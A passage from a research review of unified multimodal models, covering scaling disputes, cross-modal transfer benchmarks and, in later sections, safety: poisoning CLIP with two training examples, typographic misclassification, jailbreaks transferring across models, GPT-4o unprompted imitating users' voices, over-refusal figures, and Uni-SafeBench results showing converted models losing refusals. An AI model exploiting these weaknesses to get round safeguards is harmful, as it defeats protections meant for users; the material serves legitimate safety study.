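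The findings on image generation conflict more sharply. In Khandelwal and colleagues' fit, text strongly interferes with image generation. Tong and colleagues, however, trained models on different combinations of up to 100 billion tokens of text and of visual data, and found that adding text to a fixed amount of visual data consistently improved image generation.

The two groups' networks predict different things. Khandelwal and colleagues' models predict Emu3.5's codes and get no credit for a near miss. Knowing what a sentence means helps little in choosing between two codes for almost the same patch of grass. Tong and colleagues' models predict SigLIP 2's vectors, which the encoder learned to produce from images paired with text, so understanding language helps a network predict them. This difference would explain why text helps in one case and not in the other, but nobody has tested it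 by changing only the image representation. The choice of benchmark can't be the whole explanation, because adding text improved the diffusion loss as well as the scores for matching pictures to prompts.

The studies also disagree about whether experts specialise by modality, as they did in Tong and colleagues' model. Khandelwal and colleagues compared how often each expert received tokens from each modality, using a measure that is 0 when two distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. In their largest models it was between 0.003 and 0.005, which means text, images and sound used the same experts in nearly the same proportions. The separation was smaller in larger models.

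Both groups trained with a rule that encourages the router to send each expert an equal share of the tokens, but the rule has different effects in the two set-ups. Khandelwal and colleagues' models have 16 experts, so an equal share is about 6% of the tokens. In some of the mixtures they examined, images were only 5% of the data, so an expert that handled only images would fall short of its share. Tong and colleagues' model had 256 smaller experts, so even a modality with a small share of the data could fill several of them. It had also trained on a trillion tokens, about ten times as many as Khandelwal and colleagues' models, which gave the router longer to sort them.

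So specialised experts can't explain why modalities sometimes coexist well. Khandelwal and colleagues suggest at one point that routing isolates the modalities, because text loss stayed flat when they replaced some of the images in the mixture with audio. Their own routing data contradict this. A simpler explanation is that the swap was too small to matter. By the law's coefficients, going from 45 billion tokens of images and 5 billion of audio to 25 billion of each changes the effective amount of text by about 10%, and the data term of the text loss by only about 3%.

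The studies also differ on how to divide additional computation between a larger model and more data. The table gives the exponents: model size and amount of data should each grow in proportion to total computation raised to the power shown. If both exponents are 0.50, a hundred times more computation calls for a model ten times larger and ten times more data.

| Study | Text: model size, data | Vision: model size, data | How the study counts weights |
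|---|---|---|---|
| Khandelwal and colleagues | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50, 0.50 | All weights |
| Tong and colleagues, no experts | 0.47, 0.53 | 0.37, 0.63 | All weights |
| Tong and colleagues, with experts | 0.41, 0.59 | 0.36, 0.64 | Active weights |
| Wu and colleagues, July | 0.65, 0.35 | 0.69, 0.31 to 0.62, 0.38 | Active weights |
| Shukor and colleagues (Apple) | – | 0.53, 0.47 | All weights |

In Tong and colleagues' models without experts, images need more data relative to text as the model grows. Compared with a model of a billion weights, this relative demand is 14 times as high at 100 billion weights and 51 times as high at a trillion. No training mixture could then suit both modalities. Khandelwal and colleagues' figures imply no such problem for images, but they find that audio needs larger models more than it needs more data, with exponents of 0.62 for model size and 0.38 for data.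 Wu and colleagues' figures for vision measure how well a model predicts the text around an image, which is a different task from generating the image. Developers can't safely apply any of these numbers to a different set-up.

### The experiment that would settle it

A decisive test would change the disputed features one at a time within a single set-up. Khandelwal and colleagues' 8.3-billion-weight model would be a reasonable base. Every version would train on the same amount of text. One would add video without captions, another captioned images, and a third the same captions with blanks in place of the images. If the second and third versions performed equally worse on text and the first performed no worse, captions would be the cause.

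The version trained with captioned images would then need an otherwise identical version that uses SigLIP 2's vectors and flow matching instead of Emu3.5's codes. If adding text harmed image generation with the codes but improved it with the vectors, the choice of tokeniser would explain most of the conflict. Further training runs would repeat Tong and colleagues' comparison of architectures, with both the total number of weights and the computation per token held equal.

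Each version would need two text-only baselines, one trained on the same text and one trained with the same amount of computation, and separate scores for reading images, generating images and writing code. It would also need several runs from different random starting points. Khandelwal and colleagues found that the starting point changed the loss by less than 0.3%, but scores on the coding benchmark MBPP+ varied by several points between checkpoints of the same run.

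Most of the test's computation would come from its scale. Training Khandelwal and colleagues' 8.3-billion-weight model on 150 billion tokens took about $2.3 \times 10^{21}$ operations. Each version of a model with 10 billion active weights, trained on a trillion tokens, would take about 26 times as many. The test should also include sound, even though that would add more computation. Audio lost the most capacity in the only one of the three studies that included it, and Tong and colleagues and Wu and colleagues have no results that could confirm or contradict this.

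## Whether skills learned in one modality carry over to the others

The training studies measured how well a model handles each modality, but not whether a skill that works in one also works in another. A network might solve a chess problem given as text but fail on a diagram of the same position, although the same weights process both. Researchers test trained models for this either by asking the same question in different forms or by setting tasks in which one ability has to support another.

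### The same question in text and in pictures

Some subjects have two standard notations, one in text and one in images, that carry almost exactly the same information. *SEAM* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) uses four such subjects for 3,200 multiple-choice questions, each of which a model can answer from the text or the image alone. GPT-5 had the highest average accuracy of the 21 models tested, answering 80.4% of the questions correctly from text and 63.2% from images. Guessing would give 25%.

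| Subject | Text form | Image form | GPT-5, text → image | Claude Opus 4.1, text → image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | String of letters and digits | Board | 71.0 → 74.6 | 80.6 → 71.8 |
| Chemistry | String of atoms and bonds | Structural diagram | 91.0 → 75.8 | 94.5 → 85.1 |
| Music | Letter notation | Sheet music | 80.6 → 34.3 | 58.1 → 34.8 |
| Graphs | Table of connections | Points joined by lines | 79.1 → 68.4 | 97.4 → 39.4 |

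GPT-5 gave the same answer to both forms of a question 62.7% of the time. Some agreement would occur even if the two answers had nothing to do with each other. With accuracies $p_T$ for text and $p_I$ for images, and wrong answers spread evenly over three options, the expected rate is

$$a = p_T\,p_I + \frac{(1-p_T)(1-p_I)}{3}$$

The first term covers questions where both answers are right, and the second covers those where both are wrong in the same way. Together they come to 53% for GPT-5. Some questions are probably easy in either form, which would explain part of the other ten points, so there is little evidence that the same reasoning produces both answers.

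Tang and colleagues offer one explanation for errors on images and another for errors on text. Models reported nonexistent connections in graphs when the edge of an image patch fell near a crossing of lines, and tokenizers split chess and chemistry strings at meaningless points. The researchers tested the tokenizer explanation by giving each chess piece its own token, and Qwen2.5-VL-72B scored 54.0%, compared with 54.2% without the change. The tokenizer could still be a cause, because the model had not trained on strings split that way.

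The latest figures on the gap between text and images come from *TokenSwap* (Hua, Bishop and colleagues, July 2026), which replaced words such as "cards" or "gas tank" in general-knowledge questions with pictures of those things. All 42 models tested did worse with the pictures. Scores fell by an average of 19.6 percentage points, with losses ranging from 4.2 for Gemini 3 Flash to 47.4 for InternVL2-8B, an older open model. The newest models tested were of the GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 and Claude 4.6 generation, which the developers have since replaced.

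Two control experiments narrow down the cause of the lost accuracy. Adding blank white images to the original text changed accuracy by at most one point, so longer input doesn't explain the loss. Replacing each word with an image of the printed word lowered accuracy much less than replacing it with a picture of the thing it names. Most of the loss therefore comes from recognising natural pictures rather than from receiving words as images.

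Some of the pictures were ambiguous. Two people identified the intended concept 92% and 89% of the time, and a question contains 4.6 pictures on average, so even a careful person would often misread one. But if ambiguity were the main cause, Gemini 3 Flash could hardly have lost only 4.2 points. (Gemini also drew the pictures, which may have helped it a little.)

Models trained to reason at length lost 10.1 points on average, compared with 25.5 for the others. Prompting an ordinary model to reason step by step did not reliably narrow the gap, and ten times more training compute was associated with a gap only 2.8 points smaller. A model's gap also depends on the test used. Across eight models evaluated on both TokenSwap and SEAM, the loss on one test had almost no correlation with the loss on the other.

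Training that targets the gap between modalities narrows it more effectively than scale does. Hua and colleagues reduced the gap by adding questions with swapped-in pictures to the training data, without harming performance on text. *Reading, Not Thinking* (2026) deals with text given to a model as an image, such as a screenshot. Light training on the model's own written reasoning, paired with the image version of each question, raised accuracy on images to at least the level of text. The skill was evidently in the weights already, but the model needed training to apply it to image input.

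### The same question typed and spoken

Speech shows a similar gap, which depends heavily on the task. In *Geometric Alignment without Functional Equivalence*, Hsu, Tian and colleagues (2026) gave four open models the same questions typed and spoken, using questions whose answers depend only on the words. All four did worse with speech. Qwen2.5-Omni's score fell from 73.5% to 70.2% on general knowledge, and from 72.7% to 59.9% on the reasoning problems in VoiceBench, a standard test suite for voice assistants.

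Most of the second drop came from one kind of problem, in which the model has to follow a chain of statements about who is lying. Qwen2.5-Omni solved 89.6% of these when they were typed and 52.0% when they were spoken, which is close to the 50% expected from guessing. On navigation problems, it scored 58.0% in both formats.

A pipeline that transcribed the recording and passed the text to the same language model did better than direct speech on the reasoning problems, scoring 67.4%, but worse on general knowledge, scoring 59.2%. Hsu and colleagues caution that the pipeline also changes how the question and its options reach the model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of transcription. On questions whose answers can depend on stress, emotion or background sound, Qwen2.5-Omni did 34.3 points better with the recording than with text alone, though part of that gap came from how it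 formatted its answers. The stress on "members" in the Siân's Bikes request is one such cue.

To locate the problem, Hsu and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-Omni's internal vectors for the two versions of each question. The vectors became similar in the middle layers, but the model's preference for the correct answer over its rivals diverged between the two versions in the last six of 28 layers. Attention was also more scattered for speech, with 90% of it spread over 3.7 times as many tokens in the late layers. Editing the attention while holding the input fixed changed how sharply the model separated the possible answers, but did not necessarily make it right more often. Compressing the speech into fewer tokens did fix some of the errors that occurred only with speech. The debate about whether representations converge depends on measurements like these, and here similar representations did not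 produce the same answers.

*Minimizing Modality Gap from the Input Side* (May 2026) confirms that harder reasoning widens the gap between speech and text. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B lost an average of 3.1% on ordinary benchmarks and 19.7% on reasoning-heavy ones. The paper proposes making speech input resemble text while keeping the rhythm and tone of the voice. A 7-billion-weight model built this way had an average gap of 0.7% on the ordinary benchmarks and the smallest gap of the models compared on the harder ones. The method works by bringing speech closer to text, the form in which the language model learned to reason, which is a different aim from making one network reason equally well in any modality.

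Commercial voice products show larger losses. In *Voice Evaluation of Reasoning Ability* (2025), GPT-5 solved 74.8% of mathematics problems in text, while OpenAI's GPT-realtime solved 6.1% by voice. *τ-Voice* (2026) gave voice and text agents the same tasks. With clean audio, the best voice agent completed 51% against GPT-5's 85% in one comparison, and 68% against 82% in another. The voice and text systems are separate products with different time limits on their answers, so these figures show how much performance a customer loses by speaking instead of typing, but are weak evidence of how skills transfer within one network.

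The controlled tests do not settle the case against full sharing either, because most of the open models in them attach encoders to an existing language model, and none of the tests compares such a model with a fully shared one trained on the same data. They do show that a model can accept a modality as input without having full ability in it.

### Drawing to understand, understanding to draw

A model that can both interpret and generate pictures might use each ability to improve the other. *RealUnify* (Shi, Dong and colleagues, 2025) tests this with 1,000 tasks. In 600 of them, the model has to reason before it can draw the right picture, for example by tracing what a short program would output. The other 400 are questions about an image, such as a maze or a photograph cut up and shuffled, and drawing a sketch should make them easier to answer.

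Models attempted each task directly and then, where they could, in two steps. For the drawing tasks, they first wrote out the solution and then drew from it. For the questions, they first drew an intermediate picture and then used it to answer. Scores are percentages.

| System | Drawing tasks: direct | Drawing tasks: writing first | Picture questions: direct | Picture questions: drawing first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
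| Bagel | 32.7 | 47.7 | 39.3 | 35.8 |
| OneCAT | 37.5 | 39.0 | 31.3 | 29.3 |
| Nano Banana (2025 version) | 63.0 | – | 31.8 | – |
| Specialist pair: Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-Image-1 | – | 72.7 | 54.8 (Gemini alone) | 31.8 |

Bagel's score rose by 15 points when it wrote out the solution before drawing, and from 7% to 40% on the program-tracing tasks. The same network could produce the solution as text, but that ability had little effect on its drawings unless it wrote the solution first. Human judges scored the pictures slightly lower than the automatic judge did, but found nearly the same gain.

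The specialist pair's lead over Bagel is weaker evidence, because the pair consists of two large commercial models and Bagel is a research model with only about 7 billion active weights. Nano Banana came within ten points of the pair without a separate writing step. Shi and colleagues count Nano Banana as unified, though Google doesn't say how many networks the model uses.

On the picture questions, drawing first lowered the average score of every model that could do it, and the specialists' scores fell most. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 54.8% alone and 31.8% when it worked from GPT-Image-1's drawings. On questions that involved tracking a series of colour changes, its score fell from 73% to 27%. Unification can't be the cause of these drops, because the two models are separate. Image generators make mistakes in the details these questions depend on, and working from a wrong sketch gives worse results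 than working without one.

*UniG2U-Bench* compared unified models with the image-reading models they were built from, or the closest available match. The unified models did worse on most of its 3,000 questions, even when they answered without drawing anything. *UniG2U-Bench* attributes this to interference between the two training objectives. It rejects forgetting as the cause because the models kept training on image questions, but they could still have lost some ability despite that training. The unified models did better on spatial reasoning, visual illusions and problems that take several rounds.

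*Context Unrolling in Omni Models* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports more encouraging results for a unified model with 3 billion active weights that learned from text, images, video and 3D geometry. When the model wrote a detailed description and produced a rough set of visual tokens before drawing, its score for following prompts rose from 29.3 to 53.4. On about 200 spatial questions, its accuracy rose from 27.1% to 28.2% with written reasoning, and to 34.2% when it first generated views of the scene from other angles. The larger gain is only about 14 questions, and the developers selected the questions themselves from a public benchmark. The result still suggests that drawing can help if a model has been trained to draw the kind of picture the question needs.

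Some tasks are better covered by visual training data than by text, which may explain why the benefit appears mainly in spatial tasks. *Visual Generation Unlocks Human-Like Reasoning through Multimodal World Models* (2026) gives the example of folding paper, which many online videos show but few texts describe in detail. A model should therefore do better by picturing the next fold than by describing it. The paper derives this prediction from a general result about learning under a mismatch between training data and task, and the prediction fits the pattern in *UniG2U-Bench*.

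Architecture also affects whether skills carry over. *Uncovering Understanding-Generation Synergy in Native Unified Multimodal Models* (2026) moved all visual tokens into a branch with its own weights. Training that model on both tasks made it much better at generating images than training on generation alone, but worse at understanding them than training on understanding alone. Even without training on generation, the model with the separate branch understood images less well than a network that used the same weights for text and images, particularly when the images contained writing. This result directly supports sharing all weights, at least for understanding images, but the visual branch started from scratch and may have just needed more training.

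The choice of training tasks can also make image understanding and image generation support each other. In *Generation Enhances Understanding in Unified Multimodal Models via Multi-Representation Generation* (2026), further training on image questions alone sharply reduced the quality of generated pictures, but also training the model to generate depth maps and object outlines improved both abilities. Generating a depth map requires information about which objects are nearer, as does answering questions about distance.

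### Reasoning learned from text

Practice at reasoning in text carries over to sound and video, according to *Text-Centric Post-Training for Omni-Modal Reasoning*, an October 2026 study by Cheng, Wang and colleagues at Shanghai Jiao Tong University (not the AR-Omni team). The researchers first asked nine models simple questions about videos. They kept the questions that every model answered correctly and combined the facts into questions needing two or three steps. Accuracy was only 64.1% on the two-step questions and 62.3% on the three-step ones, so the models often failed to combine facts they had identified correctly on their own.

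The researchers then trained Qwen2.5-Omni-7B on text alone, first on worked examples and then by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. Its average over nine scores for reasoning about sound and video rose from 39.8 to 49.4. Training on audio and video instead raised the average to 47.4 and took more than twice as many GPU-hours. Text-only training lowered the average for plain perception from 77.4 to 76.4. A short final round on audio and video raised perception to 78.5 but lowered reasoning to 48.5.

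The best results came from questions about scripts that describe the events and dialogue in a series of scenes. Replacing the scripts with general and mathematical questions in the reinforcement learning stage gave an average of 42.0. Scripts written entirely by a text-only language model still gave 47.5. The skill that carried over was mainly keeping track of people and events, and perhaps also handling multiple-choice questions, which came with the scripts. Smaller models from Google's Gemma 4 family gained less, 3 to 5 points.

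Cheng and colleagues also tested how separate reasoning and perception are inside a 3-billion-weight version of the model. Training changes the weights along a gradient, the direction that lowers the loss fastest. From the reasoning gradient $g_R$ they removed the part that pointed along the perception gradient $g_P$:

$$r = g_R - \frac{g_P^{\top} g_R}{\lVert g_P\rVert^2}\,g_P$$

A small step along $r$ kept 81.7% of the improvement in reasoning and left perception almost unchanged, so the two skills are largely separable. They aren't independent, because the ordinary step, without the removal, also lowered the perception loss by about 2%.

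Training on text also helps models generate speech. In *Quantifying the Generation Modality Gap in Speech-Text Language Models*, Chou, Zhou and Livescu (2026) trained speech-only, text-only and combined models on matched data. Adding text made the content of generated speech more coherent, closing much of the gap with far larger speech-only models. But it barely changed the accuracy of individual speech sounds, and it made the voice less like the original speaker's.

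Skills can also carry over from images to text. Wu and colleagues' comparison of real images with blanks had already found gains in spatial reasoning from written descriptions, and *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) looked for the cause inside the network. In several architectures, deleting one direction associated with vision and language from the internal vectors made models worse at spatial problems stated entirely in words, but not at logic problems. If the visual and text abilities were separate, damaging the visual part would not affect text problems. The result supports training modalities together more than it supports any one way of sharing weights. In some of the models, training on images had only strengthened a spatial pattern they already had.

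## Three views of what consolidation does to safety

Models learn to refuse harmful requests, so refusal may carry over between modalities as unevenly as other skills do. A model that can follow a chain of reasoning in text but loses track of it in speech might also refuse a typed request but grant the same request when it is spoken. People who work on AI safety disagree about whether this makes a unified model riskier than a set of specialized models.

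In consolidation, more abilities move into one network and more products use that network. These changes usually happen together, but either can happen alone. A text-only model can serve thousands of products, and a hospital could run a unified model that nobody else uses.

### One fault in every product

The argument that consolidation raises risk goes back to *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021), a survey from Stanford. The survey coined the term "foundation model" for a model trained on broad data that developers can adapt to many tasks. It used "homogenisation" to describe many applications relying on the same few methods and models. By 2021, almost every leading language system was adapted from one of a few models, such as Google's BERT. An improvement to one of these models could benefit every system built on it, but those systems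 could also inherit its defects.

Homogenisation has gone further since then. Codex, for example, has gone from a separate programming model to a product that runs on OpenAI's general models. Applied to unified models, the argument has three premises:

1. Products built on a shared model inherit its faults.
2. Each modality the model accepts gives people another way to trigger those faults.
3. Abilities that are safe separately can be dangerous together, and a single network may combine them without anyone deciding that it should.

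If all three are true, a developer that merges its models has to make faults rarer just to keep the overall risk the same.

An attacker can introduce a fault into a shared model by changing very little of its training data. Bommasani and colleagues cite research on models like CLIP, OpenAI's network for matching images with text, in which altering as few as two of three million training examples was enough. An extra modality can also cause errors for customers who don't need it. CLIP once classified an apple as an iPod because someone had stuck a label reading "iPod" on it. A face-recognition system built on CLIP would need only its vision, but it would still react to writing, so words printed on clothing might cause mistakes.

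OpenAI found in testing that GPT-4o rarely, but sometimes, answered in an imitation of the user's voice, an unplanned combination of abilities. OpenAI's earlier voice pipeline could not have done this, because the part that produced speech received only text.

Pictures raise a similar concern. When OpenAI added image generation to GPT-4o, it warned that the new abilities, "alone and in new combinations", could create risks that earlier models had not. One example was schematics and instructions for making weapons, which require technical knowledge, accurate drawing and legible lettering together. A year later, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) described a test in which a bioweapons expert examined pictures the model had produced in response to dangerous requests and judged a few accurate enough to possibly help a novice. OpenAI therefore applied the safeguards it uses for models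 with high biological capability.

The case against consolidation is weaker if separate models would have failed together anyway. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) cites several studies in which the same jailbreaks (prompts that get around safety training) worked on different language models. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) found that sharing training data also seems to make systems fail the same people. A company that uses five models trained on much the same web pages therefore gets less protection than it would from five independent models.

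Faults might also disappear when developers adapt a model. In *Homogeneity vs heterogeneity in AI takeoff scenarios*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong about how alike future AI systems will be, one participant expected systems to share algorithms but differ in their fine-tuning data. The participant thought fine-tuning would strongly affect whether a system pursued the goals its developers intended, but still expected systems to be alike in this respect because people would work to make them safe, not because they shared algorithms. The original poster replied that fine-tuning matters only up to a point, and that once a model is general enough, adapting it mostly selects a task and leaves its aims unchanged. This reply is most convincing for products that run the same weights with different instructions. A customer who retrains the weights could remove a fault or introduce a new one.

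### One model to protect

Bommasani and colleagues also made the opposing argument, comparing a foundation model to an operating system. Attackers have good reason to target an operating system because so many applications depend on it, but its developer can spend far more on security than the developer of any one application. Applications that inherit a model's weaknesses can also inherit its protections, so the shared model could serve as a "choke point" for security. Developers would have one model to align and defend, and each improvement would reach every product.

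OpenAI has made similar claims about its products. The whiteboard in its launch post for image generation lists a "unified post-training stack" among the advantages of a single transformer. Post-training includes safety training, so the hope is that a model can learn a rule once and apply it in every modality. OpenAI reported that GPT-4o's refusals transferred well from text to speech. But *Does Unification Come at a Cost?* found that current unified models do not consistently keep the safety training of the language models they were built from.

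A model that understands a whole request may also judge it better than a filter that looks for forbidden words. "Put this man in a prison cell" is harmless if the attached picture is of a cartoon burglar, but could produce a damaging fake if the picture is a photograph of a politician. A filter that checks only the text can't distinguish the two requests.

OpenAI's rules have become more precise as its image models have improved. With its earlier DALL·E models, it tried to block all pictures of public figures. With GPT-4o, it allowed pictures of adult public figures but tried to block those that broke its rules on matters such as violence, hatred or sexual content. In *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*, the company's head of model behaviour described the launch as part of a move away from "blanket refusals in sensitive areas".

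Test results for Images 2.0 partly support this argument. Its thinking mode reasons about a request, and can search the web, before it draws. On prompts designed to produce violations, OpenAI found that 6.7% of the thinking mode's pictures broke the rules, compared with 22.0% of the standard mode's. The company credits training that teaches the thinking model to turn a harmful request into a safe picture. However, the filters caught only 87.5% of the thinking mode's violations, compared with 96.1% of the standard mode's. About 0.8% of all pictures in the thinking mode and 0.9% in the standard mode would therefore have reached the user as violations, so the thinking mode was only slightly safer after filtering.

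OpenAI tested GPT-4o with filters on prompts and finished images, both with and without refusals by the chat model. Each cell gives the rate with filters alone, then the rate with refusals added.

| Test prompts | Unsafe results | Acceptable requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| From human testers trying to get around the safeguards | 4.5% → 2.9% | 5.9% → 14.4% |
| Generated automatically to test the rules | 3.1% → 2.5% | 10.1% → 17.0% |
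| Based on real-world scenarios | 7.1% → 6.8% | 0.4% → 0.7% |

On the human testers' prompts, the chat model prevented about a third of the remaining unsafe results but more than doubled mistaken refusals. It made little difference on the realistic prompts. Any layer can block a request, so adding one tends to increase both correct and mistaken refusals. These figures therefore do not prove that the chat model is a worse judge than the filters. A fairer test would have the two judge the same requests separately.

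OpenAI also uses a separate model, trained to reason about the company's content policies, to check the finished picture. This monitor needs to understand images and text together, which is a good argument for multimodal input, but it doesn't need to share weights with the image generator. Keeping them separate could even be safer, because a trick that works on the generator may not work on the monitor.

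### The system as the unit of risk

Even a model that understands everything in a conversation lacks information about what the user will do afterwards. In AI Snake Oil's *AI safety is not a model property*, computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the example of phishing, in which criminals use emails to lure people to harmful websites. The email itself may be an ordinary message about a deadline. It is malicious because of the page it links to, which the model never receives. To be sure of never writing a phishing email, the model would have to refuse to write any emails.

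The same problem limits the argument that a unified model can assess image requests better. A model asked for an intimate picture of a real person cannot check whether that person consented, however well it interprets the photograph and the instructions. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want most defences against misuse placed outside the model. Their examples include email scanners, lists of blocked web addresses and reviews of an account's past activity.

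A third view is that the number of networks in a product matters little to its safety. A language model that can call an image generator, a speech synthesiser and a program that runs code already combines the abilities of a unified model. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) made a similar point about downstream developers, who can create systems with new capabilities by connecting a model to other models, tools and online services. If what people can do with a system depends on the abilities it combines, and tool calls combine them as well as shared weights do, then two systems with the same abilities, users and safeguards should be equally risky.

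OpenAI's image products fit this view well. OpenAI called GPT-4o's image generator "natively embedded", yet the chat model reached it through a tool call, with filters before and after. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* reports tests of a later version with adversarial prompts about sexual content. The main model produced an acceptable image for only 10.4% of the prompts. The moderation system blocked 89.1%, and 0.5% produced a violation that would have reached the user. Testing the image generator alone would have been a very misleading measure of the product's safety.

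Engineers in other industries already assess safety in this way. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) explains that traditional safety engineering considers a self-driving car together with the roads, speed limits and weather it will face. Safety work on the most advanced AI models, by contrast, usually concerns risks that don't depend on a particular use, such as a model escaping human control.

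Sharing weights does not guarantee that a model can combine its abilities, either. Bagel drew far more accurately when it first wrote out the solution, explicitly using text to pass it to the drawing step, as tool-using systems routinely do.

But tool calls and shared weights aren't fully equivalent. A tool receives only what the software sends it. For a pipeline to imitate a user's voice, a developer would have to build a connection that passes the user's recording to a voice-cloning tool, and could log every use. In GPT-4o, the connection existed without anyone asking for it. Architecture affects which combinations of abilities arise by default and where a developer can inspect or block them, even if a determined developer could assemble the same abilities either way.

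The third view also depends on someone controlling the whole system. Anyone who downloads a model's weights can run them without the developer's filters. Only the safeguards trained into the weights come with the download, and *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* warns that even these may stop working after further training.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept some limits to their argument. They say in AI Snake Oil that models should refuse to produce sexual images of children, for example, because such material is harmful however it is used. They also think their argument is weaker for accidents and prompt injection than for deliberate misuse. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to their essay, argues that some protections belong in the model and others in the system or its setting, and that developers have to decide case by case.

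### Four questions that divide the views

The three views lead to different expectations about things that researchers can measure.

| Question | Consolidation raises risk | Consolidation lowers risk | Architecture matters little |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does safety training carry over? | Refusals weaken outside text | Training in one modality protects the others | Outside safeguards can make up for gaps |
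| How does the attack surface change? | New inputs, and mixtures of them, add ways in | One network is easier to defend than many parts | A system with the same tools has similar weak points |
| Can evaluation keep up? | Combinations of abilities outgrow the tests | Thorough tests of one model help every product | Each product needs its own tests anyway |
| How correlated are failures? | One fault affects many products at once | One repair reaches many products at once | Products with different safeguards fail differently |

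The question about evaluation depends partly on how far a model's different uses rely on the same internal mechanisms. Bommasani and colleagues point out that nobody knows this. If the uses share many mechanisms, researchers could learn about several uses by studying one. Otherwise, they would have to analyse each use separately, even though the weights are the same.

OpenAI has already had to widen its tests. For Images 2.0, it saw no evidence of meaningful cybersecurity risk, reasoning that an image model can't write and run code in a way that would scale up attacks. For Images 2.5, it adapted cybersecurity tests designed for language models, telling the image model to draw its reasoning and answer inside a picture. Neither version of the model reached the company's "High" threshold, but OpenAI was now checking pictures for knowledge that earlier evaluations had looked for only in text.

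## Whether safety training survives unification and covers every modality

Many open unified models began as language models that had already learned to refuse harmful requests. Adding images or sound might weaken those refusals in text, or the refusals might hold only in text. Two benchmarks from 2026 tested for both problems in models that read and generate images. They found many unsafe outputs, but they are much weaker evidence that unification is the cause.

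### Seven ways to ask for something harmful

*Does Unification Come at a Cost?* introduced Uni-SafeBench, a set of 2,939 harmful requests covering seven tasks. Three of the tasks are to write harmful text (630 requests), generate a harmful picture from a description (390) and make a harmful edit to a harmless picture (229). In the other four, the model answers questions about an image. The harm can lie in the image, the question, both, or only the combination of an image and a question that are harmless separately.

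The researchers tested 16 models and used another model, an 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL, to judge every output for contextual and intrinsic safety. For contextual safety, the judge received a summary of what the user wanted and marked the output as safe, unsafe or a refusal. For intrinsic safety, it received only the output. "Open the panel and disconnect the red wire" is intrinsically safe but contextually unsafe if the picture shows high-voltage equipment. A gory description of a medical rescue can be intrinsically unsafe even if the user had no bad intent. An output counted as safe only if it passed both tests. The judge agreed with human annotators on about 94% of outputs for each kind of safety, but on only 80% of edited pictures when it didn't have the request.

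The clearest comparison uses the harmful text requests, which contain no images, so poor eyesight can't explain a failure.

| Model | Built from | Safe outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | – | 98.1% |
| Show-o2 | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 89.4% |
| Tar-7B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 66.0% |
| Bagel | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 51.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | – | 96.5% |
| Tar-1.5B | Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 87.6% |
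| Harmon | Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 79.7% |

Three models built from the same 7-billion-weight original lost between 9 and 47 percentage points, so the loss depends heavily on how developers convert the model. Larger size did not prevent the loss, since Tar-7B lost more than Tar-1.5B.

Chameleon, Meta's unified model from 2024, had the highest overall score, 99.3%. It refused between 93% and 99% of the harmful image questions, depending on the task, but it seems to refuse harmless ones at much the same rate. On an ordinary test of image understanding it scored 24.5%, against 83.8% for Bagel. It was more selective with text, explicitly refusing 45.6% of the harmful requests while giving safe outputs for 99.8% of them. It also did about as well as Janus-Pro, another unified model, on a test of general knowledge.

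GPT-4o scored 94.6% overall and Gemini 2.5 Flash Image 87.2%, far above Bagel's 53.1%. Gemini was tested on all seven tasks, but GPT-4o on only five, because the researchers couldn't access its image generator through OpenAI's API. The published rates imply that Gemini's outputs were safe for about 92% of the image questions and 80% of the requests to produce a text or a picture. GPT-4o might also have scored lower if it had been tested on the drawing and editing tasks.

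At least six of the open models refused no requests for pictures, which the researchers attribute to a separate image-generation process that makes refusal difficult. Between 66% and 76% of those models' outputs still counted as safe, but some may have been safe only because the models lacked the skill to draw what was requested. Bagel's pictures were safe for 90% of the requests that would invade a public figure's privacy, perhaps because it can't draw recognisable people.

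### How refusal weakens at the first word

A language model often commits itself to refusing or complying with its first token. The researchers therefore gave three models the 630 harmful text requests and recorded the probabilities each assigned to the first token of its answer. One measure was entropy:

$$H = -\sum_{v} p(v)\,\log p(v)$$

Here $p(v)$ is the probability of token $v$. Entropy is near zero when the model gives one token nearly all the probability, and grows as the probability spreads over more tokens. The researchers also added up the probabilities of tokens associated with refusal, and calculated a refusal margin, which is positive when those tokens are more likely than the alternatives.

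| First-token measure | Qwen2.5-7B | Tar-7B | Bagel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 0.097 | 0.537 | 2.880 |
| Probability of the likeliest token | 97.1% | 85.7% | 28.7% |
| Total probability of refusal tokens | 94.2% | 17.3% | 0.002% |
| Refusal margin | +7.5 | −6.4 | −11.9 |

If the entropies use natural logarithms, as is usual, Bagel's is equivalent to an even choice among about 18 tokens. The researchers suggest that unification creates a tension between precise refusals and the diversity that generation requires, which would flatten the probabilities. This explanation fits Bagel better than Tar-7B, whose probabilities for the start of a response are still fairly concentrated, but usually favor an opening that isn't a refusal.

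Refusal tokens are only a rough guide to refusals. Qwen gave them 94.2% of the probability, but the judge marked 27.3% of its answers as explicit refusals and most of the rest as harmless. The measurement shows that the change happens before the model has written anything, in a task without images. Tar also occasionally produced image tokens in answers that should have contained only text, which is a small sign of interference. But any further training that changed how the model begins its answers could produce similar figures.

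### Pictures compared with words

In *UniSAFE*, Lee, Cho and colleagues (2026) compared seven combinations of input and output more systematically. They wrote 781 descriptions of harmful pictures and 1,226 of harmful texts. Each picture description became four requests, which asked a model to draw the picture from text, edit a harmless photograph into it, combine two harmless pictures to make it, or reach it through a series of edits. Each text description became three requests for the same text, one in text alone and two involving images. They tested 15 models on the resulting 6,802 items ($781 \times 4 + 1{,}226 \times 3$).

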